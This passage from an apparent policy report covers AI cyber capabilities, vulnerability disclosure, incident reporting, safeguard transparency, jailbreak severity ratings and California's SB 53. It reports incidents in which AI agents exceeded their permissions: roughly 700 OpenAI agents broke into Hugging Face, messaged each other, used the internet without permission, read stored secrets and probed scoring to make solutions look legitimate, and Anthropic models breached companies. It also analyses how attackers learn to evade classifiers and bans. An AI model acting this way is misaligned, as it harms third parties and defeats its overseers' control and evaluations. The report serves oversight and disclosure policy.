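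OpenAI's *Daybreak* page also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, which would lower their costs, though they would still need approval. Anthropic works with an open-source foundation to help maintainers deal with reports, and notes that public models can find many flaws too. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. A small organisation without Mythos can therefore find and fix many flaws, though it will probably miss the hardest ones.

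### Who does the choosing

Private companies make most of these decisions, and their criteria leave them much discretion. OpenAI lists the factors it considers but not how it weighs them. Anthropic estimates how many people an attack would affect. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours large suppliers over, say, a small country's only power company.

The companies also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase business sales. A developer could favour its best customers without breaking its published rules, although OpenAI says that a purchase alone doesn't secure access.

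In its defence, OpenAI says it bases access on verification and wants trusted defenders everywhere to have the tools. Anthropic says it consulted the US government, the security industry and open-source maintainers before expanding Glasswing. Consultation helps, but the companies still make the final decision about who gets access.

Leaving the choice to a government would not necessarily be fairer. During the GPT-5.6 preview, far fewer organisations had access to the model than OpenAI would have chosen, and the export controls on Anthropic's models excluded people by nationality, regardless of their work. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal might be fairer, but it would need enough technical staff to decide quickly.

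### Stolen and misused accounts

Vetting can't guarantee that an approved user stays honest or that nobody steals the account. Axios reported in June that security officials and business leaders worried about spies, criminals and rogue insiders getting hold of the most capable models.

The companies have responded mainly with stronger account security. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. It also restricts the network addresses from which an organisation can connect to GPT-6 Cyber. Legal declarations and monitoring are meant to deter insiders, but a dishonest penetration tester's requests may look just like an honest one's.

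The risk also grows with the number of users. Suppose that each approved account has an independent 0.1% chance per year of theft or misuse. With 200 accounts, the chance of at least one case in a year is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

With 10,000 accounts, at least one failure is practically certain. The real failure rate could be much higher or lower, but giving more small organisations access makes at least one failure more likely. The developer can't count on preventing every case of misuse, so it has to detect misuse quickly.

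Vetting users does not stop the model itself from taking unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards add to that risk. It advises Daybreak users to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to have an automated reviewer check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training matters most for approved users, who have fewer safeguards to stop the model if it exceeds that scope.

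## How are the flaws that models find and the incidents they cause made public?

Developers usually report a software flaw privately to its maintainers, then publish the details once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. They had no comparable routine for incidents in which a model attacked someone, so in the summer of 2026 each organisation largely decided for itself how soon to disclose them and how much detail to give.

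### How coordinated disclosure works

Flaws are made public through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw to the maintainer and publishes it after a deadline. The delay allows time for a repair before attackers can read about the flaw. The deadline puts pressure on the maintainer, who could otherwise ignore the report while users didn't know they were at risk.

Anthropic says the convention is usually to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if that date comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the fix. The deadline can cause disputes. Tech Brew recalls one in 2015 between Google and Microsoft, after Google disclosed a flaw under its rigid 90-day policy.

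Anthropic is about to make its own deadlines much shorter. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets these targets for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027:

- 30 days for flaws of critical or high severity, and 45 days for others.
- 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw.
- A further 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress, or 7 days if attacks are under way.
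- After a fix appears, generally 30 more days before Anthropic publishes full technical details.

If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it will publish when the deadline passes.

Shorter deadlines look odd when maintainers are already struggling to keep up. The probable reason is that a flaw no longer stays secret for as long. Suppose that each day there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker finds the same flaw independently. Over 90 days, the chance is about 9%. If better models raise the daily chance to 1%, it becomes

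1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%,

compared with 26% over 30 days. But a shorter deadline only helps if the maintainer fixes the flaw sooner or users can protect themselves in some other way. If the fix still takes 90 days, publishing on day 30 gives every attacker 60 days to use the flaw.

Different people sometimes find the same flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public records in June 2026. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he points to several flaws that maintainers seemed to have fixed before Anthropic reported them, and to one in the encryption library OpenSSL that another group, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

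### The Mythos backlog

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. This was partly because maintainers had only just begun to receive the reports, but later figures show that timing was not the only reason. The table compares figures from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* with those on a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains. The November figures cover open-source software and include flaws that other Claude models found.

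| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By May, maintainers had fixed 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and by November they had fixed 12%. Over the same period, the number of reported flaws still unfixed roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws per day, and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to fix the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

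The real growth in reports may have been larger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates from the November totals, but duplicates may remain in the May totals. Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

Reviewing and reporting the findings are also bottlenecks. Six outside security firms check the models' findings, but by November they had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966. They confirmed 94% of those as real, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the confirmed findings. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates or flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says it has also lacked the capacity to report many real ones.

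By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside check. Some of these maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. In an earlier project with Firefox, Anthropic found 50 more inputs that crashed the program while staff were still validating and submitting the first flaw, and Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk. Sending unchecked findings saves the sender time, but the maintainer then has to weed out the mistakes. Mozilla has staff to do this, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

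By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and they were also receiving many poor-quality bug reports written by AI. Anthropic said then that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, which is hard to reconcile with the backlog. The average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

Anthropic now tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings, and includes a suggested fix where it can. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. If all of it went to the 4,458 unfixed flaws, each would get about $7,900. That could pay for many repairs if the projects can find people who know the code.

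The backlog also makes the 90-day deadline hard to apply strictly. All 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were more than 90 days old by late August. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws in this group, over 900 would still have been open in November, minus any that Anthropic later removed as duplicates. Under a strict deadline, Anthropic would have had to publish hundreds of flaws with no fix available. Its policy sensibly allows exceptions, but a deadline with hundreds of them would put little pressure on anyone.

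Garrity had raised a similar concern in June, when ten findings were past the deadline and still unpublished, and another 168 were due within a month. Anthropic had not added to its public record of findings for almost three weeks, and the record lacked the one catalogued flaw that Anthropic had named when it launched Glasswing. Anthropic did keep updating the record, and by November the dashboard included that flaw and dozens of others.

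Garrity also complained that Anthropic's disclosure timing was unclear. Anthropic said it would share details at the deadline or when a fix came out, whichever was earlier, but also that it would wait 45 days after a fix. These statements are compatible if Anthropic means that it will publish a short notice first and the full technical details later. The 2027 policy shortens these periods but keeps the unclear wording.

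### Proving that a secret finding exists

Anthropic has a partial answer to critics who can't check its unpublished findings. It uses cryptographic commitments, which work rather like sealed envelopes.

A commitment relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length. The same document always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the document, or to write a second document with the same code. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible codes.

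The process has four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a file about the flaw, including the affected project, a description, its severity and the steps to reproduce it.
2. It calculates the file's code and publishes only that code and a date.
3. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the file.
4. Anyone can repeat the calculation on the file and check that the code matches.

A match shows that Anthropic had this exact file when the code became public. The company could not have taken credit for someone else's later discovery or improved its own description afterward.

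But a match doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious. It also doesn't confirm the date beside the code, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the code went online. To check the date, a sceptic would need a copy of the list from that time. An unopened commitment shows even less, because the file behind it could contain a mistake. Anthropic had 7,349 entries on its list in November, more than the number of flaws it had reported. It keeps the codes of withdrawn and duplicate findings on the list, so it can't hide its errors by deleting them.

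Commitments also don't make a statistic representative. In November, outside firms agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 88% of the cases compared, but the comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it leaves out many of the false alarms. This makes the figure hard to compare with May's result, when the firms confirmed 62% of the flaws that Mythos had rated as serious.

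### How four organisations announced their incidents

The flaws that agents exploited in OpenAI's systems also went through coordinated disclosure. OpenAI's statement of 21 July didn't name the affected product, which is made by the software company JFrog. OpenAI named it a week later, after JFrog had released fixes. Willison (2026) counted eight flaws in JFrog's release notes with credit to OpenAI.

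| Organisation | First public notice | Time since discovery | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16 July | About 3 days | 27 July |
| OpenAI | 21 July | 1 day after linking its agents to the intrusion | 26 August |
| Anthropic | 30 July | 6 days | Further findings in August and September |
| AISI | 4 August | 7 days | Same day |

Hugging Face published its first notice three days after it cut off the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not know which model was behind the attack and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens. Users could do this without knowing who was responsible, so delaying the notice until the company found out would have put them at greater risk.

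Hugging Face's detailed timeline of 27 July needed several corrections. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, records that the company corrected the length of the campaign, which lasted about four and a half days in total but only two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. The company also softened its claim that the agents had reached the answers to the test. Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure as long as the organisation dates and explains them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that Hugging Face had "quietly updated" its post to say that the cloud company Modal had not been hacked. A prominent note would have been fairer to Modal.

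OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report but gave no date. It added some facts on 28 July and more in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. It gave a full account 36 days after first telling the public.

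OpenAI's first statement left out important information, including the warnings that staff had received. OpenAI later disclosed that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission as early as late May. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents were involved, whereas earlier reports had mentioned one or two. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

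The explanation for the agents' attack also changed. In July, OpenAI said that all the evidence pointed to a search for the test's solutions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that the agents could already produce the solutions by the time of the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make those solutions look legitimate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's scoring system didn't check for this, so the agents gained nothing. Another developer relying on the July account might have concluded that it only needed to hide the solutions better.

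The outside review makes OpenAI's account more credible, but its scope was narrow. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices and say that, apart from exceptions marked in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to cover only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June and OpenAI's response after the attack.

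OpenAI's 37-page report covers those periods but doesn't include the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, and the company didn't answer Forlini's question about them. Their wording could help explain what happened, since AISI found that unclear instructions had contributed to its own incident. OpenAI also didn't name one affected service and was still reviewing how staff had handled the early signs.

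Anthropic found its first three incidents by 24 July and published them six days later. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the company notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The three-day wait before notifying them may matter more than the delay in telling the public, because an organisation that hasn't noticed a break-in can't protect itself. Anthropic described in detail what its models had done but did not name the victims. It later made substantial corrections, reporting a fourth incident it found in August and withdrawing its explanation of the first three in September. The basic facts held up much better than the early judgement that the models were not mainly at fault.

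**AISI** took a week to make its announcement but published a full technical report with it. It had already told the developer platform GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI admitted that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved, and said what it still didn't know. It planned an outside review by METR. No major correction to its account is publicly known.

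Of the four, AISI probably balanced speed and completeness best, but it had an easier job because it had 122 runs from one test to examine, whereas OpenAI had to trace activity over more than two months and across several companies. OpenAI could still have mentioned the earlier warnings long before 26 August, even if it had not finished investigating them.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents beyond those in these announcements, across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to keep systematic records and let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the developers' own findings.

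### Should a report include the details of the attack?

Hugging Face published specific code and evidence in its July timeline, while OpenAI described the attack almost entirely in words. Willison called the timeline "a crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches". Defenders can use such a document to look for similar weaknesses and signs of intrusion in their own systems, and other researchers can use it to check the company's conclusions, but attackers can also learn from it.

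The danger depends partly on who has to install the fix. Hugging Face could repair its own servers and protect all its users at once, so it gave away little by describing those particular flaws afterwards. JFrog's product also runs on customers' own systems, and each of those customers has to update it. If 5% of the remaining customers updated each day, the share still exposed after 30 days would be

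0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%,

compared with 10% after 45 days. On these invented numbers, Anthropic's move from 45 to 30 days would double the share of users at risk when the full details came out.

Waiting to publish the details of a flaw also protects users less than it used to. A capable attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, as the rush of purported exploits after the PHP repairs in October suggested. Defenders who don't have the details may be unable to tell whether someone has already broken in. Anthropic's policy therefore allows earlier publication if the details are already public or would help stop attacks in progress.

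A reasonable compromise is to publish the name of the affected product, the vulnerable versions and the signs of an intrusion as soon as a fix exists, and to withhold working attack code until most users have updated. Some attack techniques will remain useful after the flaw is fixed, but experienced attackers probably know many of them already.

Much of what other developers most need to know carries far less risk, such as which alarms went off, who saw them, why nobody stopped the test and what the agents had permission to do. OpenAI could have left out all the attack code and still published the agents' instructions and a full explanation of why staff let the June run continue.

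## How much of a protocol can be published without helping attackers?

Developers can publish most of a protocol at little risk. An attacker learns hardly anything useful from the wording of a threshold, a test score or the fact that a model has classifiers. Unfixed weaknesses and a classifier's exact decision rules are much more useful to an attacker, and developers mostly keep these secret. Measurements of how strong the safeguards are present a harder choice, because outsiders need them to judge whether a model is safe to release, but more detailed figures also give attackers more help.

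### What attackers and overseers learn

OpenAI's published definition of "Critical" lets overseers, such as regulators, customers and outside researchers, check the company's decisions against its own words, and it doesn't help anyone break into a browser. Outsiders couldn't have asked whether two targets count as "many" if OpenAI had kept the definition private.

Publishing test scores is nearly as harmless. Criminals may use them to choose a model to misuse, but they can also learn this from advertising. Overseers learn much more when the developer also explains how it ran the test. For example, OpenAI did not make clear in its 1 September statement how much experts had helped Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. Two days later, in the GPT-6 Astra system card, it explained that the experts supervised the model only for safety and to validate its results, and could not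 give it ideas or steer its research.

The card also says that Astra's first successful browser attack took 29 hours and worked on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. The experts then asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. That request gave Astra a new goal but no hint about how to reach it, so the result is good evidence that Astra could do the work alone. OpenAI settled an important doubt by publishing these details, which tell attackers nothing they could use.

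Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro is also more informative than its headline score. The model solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, but Google explains that it found an unintended shortcut in two of them. One success in 75 attempts was enough for a challenge to count as solved. A model that succeeded in only 2% of independent attempts would therefore solve a challenge with probability

1 − 0.98⁷⁵ ≈ 78%.

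A reader who saw only "11 of 12" could easily imagine a far more reliable model.

Naming the types of safeguard gives away slightly more. Attackers learn that use of the model is monitored, although they would learn that anyway from their first blocked request. Overseers can see whether a whole type of protection is missing, such as checks on actions that nobody asked the model to take.

Publishing detailed figures for a safeguard's measured strength helps overseers but can also help attackers. Suppose two developers each test a safeguard on 1,000 harmful requests, and each safeguard blocks 990. The first misses ten requests at random, while the second misses all ten on one subject. Both developers can publish a score of 99%, but the second has left that subject unprotected. An overseer would need a breakdown by subject to notice this, and publishing that breakdown would also show attackers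 which subject to target.

Publishing exact detection rules and unfixed weaknesses saves attackers the work of finding a way past the safeguards. Overseers can use these details too, but only the few with the staff and time to test a safeguard properly. Giving those few a private copy achieves much of what publication would.

### What three developers publish

The table compares the GPT-6 Astra system card with Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It includes only material about cyberattacks.

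| Part of the protocol | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold wording | Published | Published, except for the score that triggers an alert | No cyber threshold to publish |
| Test scores | Published, without the names of some targets | Published, with little detail on the newest challenges | Published |
| Types of safeguard | Described in detail | Described in general terms | Described in detail |
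| Measured strength | Several figures | A verdict in words | Some test results |
| Exact detection rules | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Known weaknesses | Summarised | None given for the cyber safeguards | Summarised |

OpenAI gives the most figures. It breaks its jailbreak results into five categories and includes margins of error. For cyber, the refusal rate is 91.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. It also reports how well its misuse monitor performs on deliberately difficult examples. It says it may restrict or ban accounts that reach certain risk thresholds, but does not disclose those thresholds.

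Some published figures are less useful than they look. OpenAI estimates that part of its automated search for jailbreaks used 200,000 hours of computing, or about 23 years on one standard AI chip. This shows that the company took the search seriously, but a long search can still miss jailbreaks. It would be more useful to know how quickly the search was still finding new ones when it ended.

Google says much less about its safeguards. It lists filters and training among the measures it may use, and concludes that its cyber mitigations "substantially reduce the risk posed". The company used its model of attackers' costs to estimate how well the mitigations work, so it presumably had a more precise estimate than that. Publishing a rough overall figure would hardly have helped an attacker, so security is a weak reason for leaving it out.

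Google also doesn't say what score triggers its cyber alert. OpenAI publishes comparable marks for several of its biology tests, including 31% on a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, so it evidently doesn't consider publishing such numbers dangerous. It gives none for its cyber tests, probably because it relies on expert judgement of the combined results.

The comparison is a little unfair to Google because its report is ten months older than OpenAI's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on safeguards that operate while the model runs, monitoring after launch, and trusted access.

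Anthropic describes the two stages of its classifiers and reports how they did in tests. It also gives an unusually detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, naming dozens of activities as well as related subjects that the cyber classifiers don't cover, such as cheating in games. But the list describes what Anthropic intends. The trained classifiers may block more or less than that, and the company warns that their behaviour may change.

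### Can a safeguard stay secure when its design is known?

Cryptographers have a long tradition of publishing designs. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. The cipher's security should depend only on a key, a small secret that its users can easily change. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle.

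The principle is partly practical. Many people need to know how a widely used system works, so the design will probably leak. After a leak, an army can change a key in minutes, but replacing every cipher machine might take years. Modern cryptographers add that experts can find mistakes in a public design before an enemy does.

A good cipher's design can be published because its security depends only on keeping the key secret. A common 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Knowing the design doesn't shorten the search, and a wrong guess rules out only one key.

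A classifier that people can probe repeatedly has no such key. Its security depends on where it draws the line between allowed and blocked requests, and each decision reveals a little about that line. A block on one request also suggests how the classifier will treat similar ones. A good cipher's key is practically impossible to guess, but OpenAI thinks any model based on deep learning likely has some universal jailbreaks.

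The developer also can't replace a classifier as easily as a key, which it can change without blocking harmless use. After the June jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic had a new classifier in place within three weeks, but it blocked more harmless coding.

A classifier's security therefore depends partly on keeping its details secret, as a cipher's depends on keeping its key secret. OpenAI's testing offers weak evidence of this. Its internal testers did much of their work using the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI says this access makes jailbreaks easier to discover. The internal testers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. Four outside companies with less access found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, though the difference may be due to effort or to how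 each group counted.

OpenAI follows part of Kerckhoffs's advice by testing its safeguards against people who know a great deal about them, but it doesn't publish what those people know. This is sensible because it lets the company prepare for a leak without disclosing the details itself. However, outside experts can't look for mistakes in the parts that stay secret.

### How much do attackers learn anyway?

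In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain why cryptographers favour openness while armies favour secrecy. He argued that both can be right, because disclosure may help attackers and, separately, may help defenders. A battlefield trap is best kept secret because the enemy may meet it only once. Secrecy protects widely used software much less, because attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they find.

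A classifier on a public AI model resembles software in these respects, because anyone can send it requests and people share jailbreaks online. By Swire's reasoning, attackers will eventually learn much of what a developer hides, so secrecy should add little security.

But an AI company can watch attackers learn, which the maker of a program that runs on someone else's computer usually can't. Suppose, as an illustration, that an attacker needs 50 attempts with the detection rules and 1,000 without them, and that each attempt carries an independent 1% chance of a ban. The chance of finishing before a ban is

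0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

with the rules, and

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

without them. If the company never banned anyone, the attacker would succeed in both cases and secrecy would only cause a delay.

Secrecy helps less if banned attackers can return under new names and keep what they have learned. In this example, 1,000 attempts would then lead to about ten bans, which may inconvenience attackers but not stop them. Secret rules are therefore most useful to a developer that can recognise returning users, which vetted access makes easier.

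Swire's other effect, help for defenders, is also smaller for detection rules than for software. Thousands of users may have both the skill and a reason to repair published source code, but only an AI developer can repair its own classifier. Outsiders can report problems, but they can often find them by testing the product, without seeing the rules. Attackers learn little from high-level results, while customers can use them to choose a safer model and governments can use them to decide whether to intervene.

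### Is publication riskier in AI than in software?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying the disclosure habits of computer security. They argued that the effect of publication depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can quickly spread an effective solution.

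Software maintainers can often fix a flaw and send the repair to every user, even if some install it late. Many harmful uses of AI have no such repair. If a new method makes deception more convincing, for example, no software update will make people harder to fool. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore concluded that publication may favour attackers more in AI than in software.

Their paper was about AI research, and its argument only partly applies to safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change a classifier for every user at once, but a fix for one jailbreak may not stop similar ones. The case for disclosing a jailbreak therefore depends on how well and how quickly the company can fix it.

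Google has said that disclosure programmes are not the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience in June supports the view that fixes can be quick, although its fix also wrongly blocked more requests.

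Even if Google is right, this is mainly an argument against publishing the details of a jailbreak. A private report could still help the company decide what to work on.

### Summaries, private reports and redactions

Developers already publish parts of their protocols. For example, OpenAI calls the safeguards section of its Astra card a public summary of an internal report. The full report, which the company used to decide on the release, contains details that could help attackers.

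Readers of a summary can't tell whether the details the company left out are dangerous or only embarrassing. Outside investigators largely vouched for OpenAI's redactions after the Hugging Face incident, but the safeguards section has no similar statement from anyone who compared it with the full report.

Some outsiders get more information than the public. OpenAI withheld its detailed scenarios for biological attacks but showed them to selected outside experts. For cyber, it published short descriptions of its worst-case scenarios, including sabotage of industrial systems and a breach of international financial systems that causes billions of dollars in damage. Unlike ordinary users, the four companies that tested Astra's safeguards could see which stage had blocked a request.

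Governments can also get private access. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models with major new abilities.

An expert who sees the full evidence can catch problems that the public would miss, but the public has to trust the expert, and often the developer's account of what the expert said. For example, Anthropic's one-line report that US government testers judged Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong omits what the testers tried, how long they had and what they found. Private access also works only if the reviewers have time to use it and are free to say they disagree.

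Developers can also redact a public report and explain why, and some laws allow this. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, the exact configurations and the details of the attacks, because some systems may not yet have fixes. It gave a similar reason for not naming the software in a test called Sandbox Bench, in which Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one.

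These are good reasons because a reader can judge them. They also stop applying once users have installed the fixes, but OpenAI set no date for publishing the missing details. Until it does, outsiders have to trust the company's claim that the browser and operating system were "hardened", a term on which the Critical rating partly depends.

"Potentially useful to attackers" is a weaker reason to withhold information because it could cover almost anything. Companies may also have other motives for silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that companies may avoid documenting risks because plaintiffs could use the records as evidence of negligence.

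### Publishing later

Delaying publication makes sense when waiting makes it safer, as with a jailbreak that the developer is about to fix, but it is much harder to justify for an ordinary safety report. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google published its report weeks after the model, and that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". People were already using the model by then, so nobody outside Google could have used the report to question the release before it happened. The delay also kept nothing important from attackers, who could already use the model itself.

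OpenAI published the Astra card on the day of the release, which was better but still left outsiders no time to study the full evidence beforehand. It had given some warning on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities. OpenAI said it made that announcement to be open with the public and with safety and security experts about a possible shift in what models could do.

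That announcement shows how much a company can say early without giving technical details. It risked attracting thieves by revealing that OpenAI had a model worth stealing, but OpenAI tightened its protection against theft at the same time. The announcement also gave outsiders almost four weeks to prepare for the release.

A report can also change after publication. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to say more clearly that a model with no failures in a test might still fail elsewhere. It dated and explained the change, but anyone who read only the launch version missed this useful clarification.

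### A shared rating for jailbreaks

A severity rating lets a company tell others how serious a jailbreak is without describing how it works. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and had published a draft by early July. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the rating is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

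Under the draft, a jailbreak gets points for each of four factors, such as how easily others could find it, and the total gives a provisional level. If the jailbreak doesn't let attackers do more than they could with existing tools, scoring stops and the level is 0. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is expected soon, or if several jailbreaks are more harmful when combined.

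The rule against lowering a level is a good protection against a company playing down a problem, but the company could still choose low scores for the individual factors. Anthropic doesn't say in the draft who assigns those scores. Anyone who knows the details of a software flaw can recalculate its score, but outsiders can't do this for a secret jailbreak because they don't have the details they need to apply the formula.

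The level can also depend on secrecy. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets full points once it is public. This is a reasonable measure of current danger, since attackers can't use a technique they don't know about. But a low score may be out of date as soon as someone else finds the same technique. A company may also get a better rating by persuading researchers to stay silent.

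Developers don't yet rate the severity of jailbreaks on the same scale. The outside testers of Astra first asked whether a jailbreak made the model do things that OpenAI's policies forbid, and then whether it made the model less capable. They found no severe jailbreak, which sounds similar to Anthropic's result for Fable 5.1, but the two results don't show which model is harder to misuse.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft but object that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria. A company that boasts about withstanding outside tests has an obvious reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Both have direct experience of the problem. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release, and says developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity.

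Confidentiality agreements make the grades even harder to check. Under OpenAI's reward programme for biological and similar jailbreaks, researchers can't disclose their prompts or findings without permission. Anthropic's equivalent programme requires confidentiality even for jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds a technique that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

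Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing such an agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, so some skilled researchers may not take part.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want other programmes to become more like this one. They accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay secret, but think researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. They also want an independent organisation to grade submissions and publish how many jailbreaks each model has had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. Attackers would learn little from these totals except which companies are slow to make repairs, and that may be the most useful information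 for customers and governments.

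## Who checks that developers keep to their protocols?

Developers mostly check themselves. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to submit a framework to a regulator, and government institutes in the UK and the US test many of the strongest models. But nobody routinely audits whether a company did what it promised in its framework. Officials usually look into that only after an incident or a complaint.

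### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. As AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets out, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors and manage risks from their own staff's use of their models. They can choose their own thresholds and change them later, but they must publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

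A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, either in the system card or elsewhere. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition would have covered the fully automated intrusion that Google reported in November 2026 if the damage had been far greater. It seems to leave out models that make human hackers more effective, as in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, where people approved every major step. A developer could therefore satisfy the law without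 a threshold like Google's, which is based on uplift.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

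Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

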